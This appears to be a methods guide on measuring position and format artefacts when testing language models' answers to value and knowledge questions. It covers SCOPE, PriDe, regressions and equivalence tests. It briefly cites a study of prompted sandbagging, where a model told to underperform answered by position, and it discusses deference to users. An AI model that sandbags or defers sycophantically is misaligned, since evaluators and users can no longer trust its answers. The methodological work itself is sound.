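In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) propose placing correct answers according to each model's position bias, rather than equally often in every position. To estimate this bias, they send the model 1,000 null prompts, such as "If you had to pick, which would it be?", each followed by random letters as options. They measure the share of answers at each position *i* (*p*ᵢ), then put the correct answer to each real question in position *i* with a probability proportional to 1/*p*ᵢ.

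If a model picks the four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, the correct answer goes to them 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the time. A model that answered purely by position would then be right in

0.40 × 0.12 + 0.30 × 0.16 + 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.48 = 19.2%

of cases. Jeong and colleagues prove that with *n* options this "lucky rate" can never exceed 1/*n*, which is 25% here.

Placing correct answers equally often in each position already gives a lucky rate of exactly 25%, however biased the model is. SCOPE pushes the rate lower, by an amount that depends on the model, so it penalises biased models instead of neutralising the bias. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU, the lucky rate was 0.4%. By the same formula, more than 90% of the correct answers must have been in positions that the model chose in at most 4% of the null prompts. In an earlier trial, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from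 67.0% to 53.3% when the researchers put correct answers only in positions that the model rarely chose.

SCOPE also tends to place the wrong option that most resembles the correct answer far from it. A program finds this option by comparing meanings, and its position is then chosen at random, with a distance of *d* positions from the correct answer weighted by *e*^*d*. If the correct answer is first, the similar option goes second 9% of the time, third 24% and last 67%. In a trial with Claude 3 Haiku, separating the two options reduced the similar option's share from 42.2% to 33.4% and hardly changed accuracy. These percentages must be shares of the wrong answers, since the model answered about two thirds of the questions correctly.

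The SCOPE method made Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 500 common-sense questions more consistent without making more of them right. The model answered 417 questions correctly in at least three of five repeats with SCOPE, compared with 419 without it. With SCOPE, it gave the right answer all five times on 398 questions, up from 337, but it also gave the same wrong answer all five times on 59, up from 34.

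In another preliminary result, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 23.8% when the researchers both hid the labels and shuffled the options. A fault in recording the answers seems a more likely cause than the researchers' explanation, that the model had relied on shortcuts. Either change alone lowered accuracy by at most three points, and accuracy fell little when Nowak and colleagues combined dashes with reordered options.

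For the 300-item test, SCOPE's 1,000 null prompts and five repeats of each item would take 2,500 calls per model. SCOPE also needs an answer key, as Nowak and colleagues point out, and gives each model a differently arranged test. In a test that counts bad options, the tester would have to decide which option to move. Putting the bad option in a position the model avoids would make the model look more ethical, and putting the acceptable option there would make it look less ethical. Equal placement is the better default for comparing cause categories, though the null prompts remain useful as a control.

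### Writing the run sheet

A run sheet is a file with one line per planned call. In this extract, option 1 is the bad option and N is "cannot say":

| Item | Category | Round | Wording | Options from top to bottom | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-017 | "Values" | 1 | 2 | 3-4-1-2 | Standard |
| V-017 | "Values" | 1 | 2 | 3-4-1-2 | Repeat |
| K-052 | "Knowledge" | 1 | 1 | 1-2-3-4 | Standard |
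| D-088 | "Deference" | 1 | 3 | 4-1-2-3-N | Neutral option |

The tester should generate the whole sheet before seeing any answers, then repeat the audit on it. A program can check that each category has 25 bad options at each position in each round and that the wordings are equally common across categories.

Within each round, the calls should run in random order, so that a change in the model or the service doesn't affect only one category. Each call also needs a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones and confound the test of causes. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* keeps the first answer in the conversation because it studies how that answer influences the second.

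A dated plan should also state which categories to compare, how many rounds to run, how to read the answers, how to handle refusals and unparsed replies, and when to exclude an item. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* also recorded the random seed and a hash of both the prompt template and the set of cases. A hash is a short code computed from a file. The code changes if anyone edits the file, so readers can check that the materials stayed the same.

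The final report should include:

- the audit tables from before and after balancing
- the numbers of items, orders, wordings and repeats, not just the total number of calls
- the model version, dates and settings
- the bad-answer rate for each category, with the flip rate and the disagreement between identical repeats
- the number of answers at each letter and position
- the refusals, unparsed replies and items that could not rotate

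The letter counts matter even when the design is balanced. In a balanced test with two options, a model that always answers A picks the bad option exactly half the time in every category, so its averages look like those of a model with no strong views. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* calls such models "position-locked" and leaves DeepSeek out of its comparison of languages for this reason.

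## How can the results separate a format artefact from a real cause?

Once the answers are in, the tester has to decide what to compare and how far to trust the result. The quantity of interest is the difference in bad-answer rates between two cause categories, averaged over the balanced formats. With *n* formats, it is

*D* = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all formats, of ("values" rate − "knowledge" rate)

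In the earlier worked example, the bad option is at A in one format and at B in the other. In both categories, the model gives bad answers to 28% of items in the first format and 8% in the second, so *D* = ½ × [(28 − 28) + (8 − 8)] = 0. The ten-point gap in the original test arose only because the two categories had different proportions of the two formats.

### Stable-good, stable-bad and flipping items

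To see what a bad-answer rate consists of, the tester can sort the items by what happens when the order changes. The shares in the worked example are the same in both categories:

| | Share of items | Answer with the bad option at A | Answer with the bad option at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-good | 72% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Stable-bad | 8% | Bad | Bad |
| Flipping | 20% | Bad | Acceptable |

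In the original test, the model gave 24 bad answers per 100 "values" items, 8 on stable-bad items and 16 on flipping ones. A researcher who searched all 24 for a moral reason would be including 16 answers that depended on the option's letter.

With two options shown in both orders, every flipping item gets exactly one bad answer. The balanced bad-answer rate is therefore the stable-bad share plus half the flip rate. The difference between two categories splits in the same way, which helps when the model is less certain in one of them. In the earlier variant, where the letter decided 10% of "values" items and 30% of "knowledge" items, the sorting gives:

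| | Stable-bad | Flipping | Balanced bad-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Values" | 9% | 10% | 9 + 5 = 14% |
| "Knowledge" | 7% | 30% | 7 + 15 = 22% |

"Knowledge" looks worse by eight points, although it has fewer stable-bad items. The whole gap comes from flips. Among the stable items, the model picks the bad option 10% of the time in both categories. This comparison needs care in a real test, because excluding flipped items tends to remove those on which the model's confidence is lowest, and here it removes three times as many from "knowledge" as from "values".

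With four options, an item can also flip between two acceptable answers. The tester should count such items separately, since they show that the model's choice is unstable but don't raise the bad-answer rate. Items can also appear to flip because the model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester should compare the flip rate with the rate for identical repeats, as described earlier.

### A regression with cause, format and their interaction

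Sorting the items doesn't show how much of a difference could be due to chance. A regression estimates the same difference along with its uncertainty. For two categories and two formats, it can take this form:

*bad* = β₀ + β₁*C* + β₂*L* + β₃(*C* × *L*) + error

Here *bad* is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for an acceptable one. *C* is 1 for "values" and 0 for "knowledge". *L*, the layout, is +½ when the bad option is at A and −½ when it is at B.

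- β₀ is the bad-answer rate for "knowledge", averaged over the two layouts. In the worked example it is 18%.
- β₁, the cause term, is how much higher the averaged rate is for "values". This is *D*, and it is zero in the example.
- β₂, the format term, is how much the rate for "knowledge" rises when the bad option moves from B to A, here 20 points.
- β₃, the interaction, is how much more the move affects "values" than "knowledge". It is also zero in the example.

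Coding *L* as −½ and +½ makes β₁ the average difference between the categories across the two layouts. If *L* were coded 0 and 1, β₁ would be the difference in the layout coded 0, and a reader could easily mistake it for the average.

The same regression can correct for uneven placement after a test is finished. In the original version of the example, both categories had some bad options at A and some at B, so the regression can compare the categories when the bad option has the same letter, and recover a β₁ of zero. This works only if the placement had nothing to do with how hard or tempting the items were. If every bad "values" option had been at A and every bad "knowledge" option at B, no analysis could separate the effect of the category from the effect of the letter.

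Answers to the same item resemble each other, so the regression should cluster standard errors by item. Repeated answers to one item carry less information than answers to separate items, and clustering accounts for this. With 100 items per category in both orders, the standard error of *D* in the worked example is about 4.4 points. If the tester repeats every call ten times and the model always gives the same answers, the clustered standard error is still 4.4 points, but a regression that treats all 4,000 answers as independent would give 1.2.

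Gringras used a logistic regression, with errors clustered by item, to compare three scaffolds with direct questions. Logistic regression is the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, but it measures effects in odds, which can change the interaction between format and category. If a format raises one category's rate from 5% to 15% and another's from 40% to 50%, both rise by ten points, but the odds increase by a factor of 3.4 in the first category and 1.5 in the second. Testers who use logistic regression should therefore also report the differences in percentage points. Gringras did this, and calculated the intervals by resampling whole items with all their answers.

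If the analysis leaves out the interaction, an average can hide opposite effects, such as those of the map-reduce scaffold on Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in the test of deference to the user.

### Showing that a difference is absent

If β₁ is not significantly different from zero, there may still be a difference that the test was too small to detect. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined a similar mistake, treating an undetected difference as no difference, in claims that a compressed model (a version altered to use less memory or computation) performs as well as the original. None of the 16 claims audited came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equal.

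For an equivalence test, the tester decides before seeing the data how small a difference between categories would have to be not to change any conclusion, say less than five points. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of +5 or more and one to rule out a difference of −5 or less. If both are significant at the 5% level, the tester concludes that the difference lies within the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5.

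| Estimated difference (90% interval), in points | Reading with a margin of ±5 |
|---|---|
| +1 (−2 to +4) | Equivalent |
| +3 (+1.5 to +4.5) | A real difference, but too small to matter |
| +1 (−7 to +9) | Inconclusive |
| +6 (+2 to +10) | A real difference that may or may not matter |
| +12 (+7 to +17) | A difference that matters |

As the second row shows, an effect can be statistically significant and still be small enough to count as equivalent. In Gringras's experiment, the scaffold with simple tools lowered the average safety score across four benchmarks by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant, but its 90% interval ran from −1.19 to −0.30, well within the preset margin of ±2. Only four of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct questions on a single benchmark passed the equivalence test, so equivalence on average does not guarantee equivalence on each benchmark.

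The number of items needed depends on the margin *m* and on the spread of the results. For an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, it is approximately

*n* = ((1.645 + 1.282) × *SD* / *m*)²

where *SD* is the standard deviation of the difference for a single item, or for one item from each category. Singh's version has 0.842 in place of 1.282. That would be right if only one of the two tests could fail, but when the true difference is zero either can, and the chance of passing is then about 60% instead of the intended 80%. Singh's figure of 2,164 MMLU items for a margin of two points should therefore be about 3,000.

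In the worked example, the *SD* for comparing the categories is about 0.44. Establishing equivalence within ten points then requires about 170 items per category, within five points about 670, and within two points about 4,200. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. With 100 items per category, the 90% interval extends about 7.3 points on either side of the estimate, so the test could not establish equivalence within five points even if the measured difference were zero.

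Testing both formats on the same items often requires fewer items than testing each on a different set, because each item serves as its own control. When the average difference is near zero, the *SD* is roughly the square root of the share of items whose result changes. But the average difference can be small even when many results change. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 arithmetic problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of results went from right to wrong between the versions and 8.5% went from wrong to right. The same can happen when a tester changes the format, so the report should give the share of changed items next to the average.

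In a very large test, by contrast, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own processing, had more than 11,000 paired trials and for this reason reports the smallest margin that its data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does the same and calls the result an exclusion bound, because a margin taken from the data can rule out larger effects but can't establish that the remaining ones are too small to matter. For example, an interval from −7 to +9 rules out differences of nine points or more, but the result is inconclusive if a difference of five would matter.

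### Four outcomes under controls

The tester can add controls, such as balanced orders or a repaired answer extractor, and then check whether the difference between the categories has changed.

| The difference | What the tester can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishes | The original difference is no longer evidence for the cause | Whether a better test would find the cause |
| Shrinks | The format probably produced part of it | What produced the rest |
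| Survives | The artefacts that the tester controlled did not produce it | Which other explanation is right |
| Depends on the format | The model behaves differently in the two formats, or the scoring does | Which format suits the intended use |

An effect should count as gone only if an equivalence test succeeds. Even then, the control may have removed a real effect along with the artefact. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a neutral option, its ranking of lives from different countries disappeared, but the neutral answers could have covered up a real preference.

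To show that a difference has shrunk, the tester has to estimate the change itself. If a significant gap of ten points becomes a non-significant gap of six, the four-point change could still be chance. The best evidence comes from running both versions on the same items, as Gringras did when restoring the answer options in the map-reduce scaffold. The recovered share of the loss ranged from nearly all to none across models, so a tester who used only one model could have badly misjudged how much the missing options mattered.

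A difference that remains after controlling for answer format does not by itself establish the proposed cause. Huang found that GPT-5.6 Luna gave an excess of affirmative verdicts even after word, letter and position were balanced. A general tendency to agree could reasonably have explained this, but it would not predict that the excess nearly disappeared when the questions asked about opposite courses of action.

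Changing the suspected cause while keeping the format the same gives stronger evidence. If missing knowledge explains the stable-bad items, supplying the relevant fact should correct them, while an unrelated fact of the same length should not. If the model misread a term, a definition should help, as it did with "Trademarks" in the distribution contract. If the model deferred to the user, removing the user's opinion should change the answer. The prediction is less specific if the model has an unethical preference. It should then keep choosing the bad option even when it has the facts, can restate the question correctly and knows of no opinion to defer to. Each of these checks also needs balanced formats, because adding a fact also changes the prompt.

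If the difference between categories depends on the answer format, the average over formats may not match the difference in any of them. A gap of +12 points with lettered options and −12 in free text averages to zero, although the categories differ in both formats. The tester also can't apply a correction measured on another model, because format effects can differ between models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, the order of the options had a detectable effect in 20 of 90 comparisons, and most of these involved a single model, GPT-5 mini.

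### Correcting the answers afterwards

Testers can also try to remove a format effect by calculation. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is the product of two parts, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one:

observed probability of a letter ∝ prior for the letter × belief in the option's content

The *prior* is the model's preference for the letter whatever stands next to it. Since letters and positions normally go together, the prior covers both. PriDe works as follows:

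1. Choose a small sample of the items, such as 5%, and ask each one in every rotation.
2. For each item, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Every content has stood at every letter once, so the contents add the same amount to each letter's average. Any difference between the averages must come from the letters.
3. Convert these averages back into probabilities, which gives the item's prior, and average the priors over the sample.
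4. On the remaining items, which need only one order each, divide each letter's probability by its prior and choose the largest result.

Suppose the prior is 60% for A and 40% for B, and the model gives 55% to "keep quiet", listed as A, and 45% to "return the money", listed as B. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 0.55/0.60 = 0.92 for A and 0.45/0.40 = 1.13 for B, so the corrected answer is "return the money". If the model had given 90% to "keep quiet" and 10% to "return the money", the results would be 1.50 and 0.25, and the answer would stay the same. The correction therefore mainly affects answers where the probabilities are close. Zheng and colleagues found that the answers PriDe changed were usually ones in which the model had little confidence.

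The second method, the reversal product, presents every item twice, with the answers in one order and then in reverse. It multiplies each answer's probabilities from the two orders and picks the answer with the larger product. If "keep quiet" gets 55% at A and 30% at B, while "return the money" gets 45% at B and 70% at A, the products are 0.165 and 0.315, so the method picks "return the money."

Ok and colleagues compared the two methods on questions with at least three options. The percentages below are their average changes in logarithms, converted to proportional changes.

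| | Flip rate | Positional skew | Gap in accuracy between best and worst letter | Accuracy | Stable-wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | | 16.7 points | | |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

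Both methods roughly halved the accuracy gap between letters. PriDe made the flipping answers less lopsided without making flips rarer. It works on each order separately, and nothing in the calculation forces the answers to agree. The reversal product did reduce flips, partly by settling items on a wrong answer. The share of *stable-wrong* items, on which the model chose the same wrong option in every rotation, rose more than twice as much as accuracy did. In about nine in ten of the new stable-wrong items, the model settled on the option it had already chosen most often.

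This side effect is serious when diagnosing causes, because the reversal product makes some close calls look like firm misconceptions or preferences. Testers should therefore sort the items using the uncorrected answers and keep the corrected ones for estimating overall rates.

PriDe has a different weakness when used to compare categories. If the model's letter preference is stronger on "values" items than on "knowledge" items, a prior estimated from both will correct the values items too little and the knowledge items too much. Zheng and colleagues found that priors transferred reasonably well between exam subjects, but they recommend a new estimate when the material changes, so each category should have its own prior. Both methods also need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Sampling many answers can approximate them, but a tester who can make that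 many calls could usually balance the answer orders instead.

### When a format effect is evidence

A format effect can be a nuisance in one analysis and a finding in another. Flips are the clearest case, because they can reveal that a model is undecided. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, with the options in both orders:

| Sum offered | Car listed second | Car listed first |
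|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car | Car |
| $3,000 | Money (A) | Car (A) |
| $10,000 | Money | Money |

At $3,000, GPT-4o chose A both times. The paper interprets this as how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o slightly prefers the letter A, which decides the answer only when the two outcomes are about equally attractive. Under either explanation, $3,000 marks the point where the model's preference between the outcomes switches, and its consistent answers above and below that amount suggest that this preference is real.

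Other experiments also link changed answers to close calls between options. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested models on questions with 20 options and also had them judge each option alone, which removes any effect of order. In over 90% of cases where shuffling the list changed the answer, at least one of the two answers was among the model's top three candidates. The order mostly decided between options the model already favoured.

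Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, found that letter preferences were clearest on questions that models got wrong. They added "I don't know" to the options but still recorded the most likely of the original options as the model's answer. In most tests, the answers became less skewed towards particular letters, and the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on science questions rose from 52.3% to 60.7%. This fits the idea that models rely on letter preferences when they are uncertain, although the open models in these tests were small and are now old.

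If a model flips on 40% of "values" items and 10% of "knowledge" items, and the difference is not just noise between runs, the model is less settled on the values items. But a flip doesn't show whether the model finds the options equally good, doesn't know which is right or can't follow the question. Adding a neutral option can help to tell these apart, as can changing the stakes, as in the car example.

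The gap between multiple-choice and open-ended results may also show how visible options affect a model's answers. Gringras suggests that a visible option to agree elicits deference that free text does not. If so, the multiple-choice score indicates a real risk in products that offer users ready-made answers to choose from, but it is a poor guide to ordinary chat. A tester could check this without changing the scoring by asking for a free-text answer both times, listing the options in only one version of the question, and having the same judge model score all the replies without being shown which version they came from.

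A position effect can even result from a real cause, such as an instruction to underperform. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) found that a small model given this instruction chose its answers largely by position.

### Can a model with unstable answers have values?

Researchers disagree about what format effects imply for claims about a model's values. Khan and colleagues see them as a reason to doubt that the tests measure a stable property. In their experiment with rewritten cover letters, they varied the rating method as well as the model's role. The number of points on the rating scale (four, five or six) had a significant effect on five of six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating had a significant effect on three dimensions, as did rating the letters separately instead of comparing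 them. They conclude that a model largely constructs its answers in response to how the tester asks. If they are right, the values that a tester attributes to a model partly reflect the design of the questionnaire.

Huang argues that a judgment can be measured separately from the format. Each rating in that study came from a fresh conversation, so the model could not adjust one answer to match another. Agreement between different scales and wordings must therefore come from something stable in the model. In all 23 configurations, a single randomly chosen version of the rating question largely preserved the model's ranking of the dilemmas. The ratings, the balanced yes-or-no answers and the free-text decisions also gave similar rankings.

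The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't directly contradict each other. Khan and colleagues write that their work doesn't show that such tests are fundamentally invalid. Huang's data contain both patterns, since some of the models with consistent ratings also had very large yes-no biases. The likeliest explanation for both results is that a model can rank cases fairly consistently while its answers to the close cases depend on the format.

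The agreement has limits too, since all the readouts used the same familiar dilemmas and similar rankings don't imply similar rates.

A claim about values should therefore be only as precise as the agreement between answer formats allows. If a model does worse on "values" than on "knowledge" with lettered options, in free text and in ratings, the tester has good grounds to say that the categories differ in that direction. If the size of the gap varies widely between formats, the tester should report it separately for each one.
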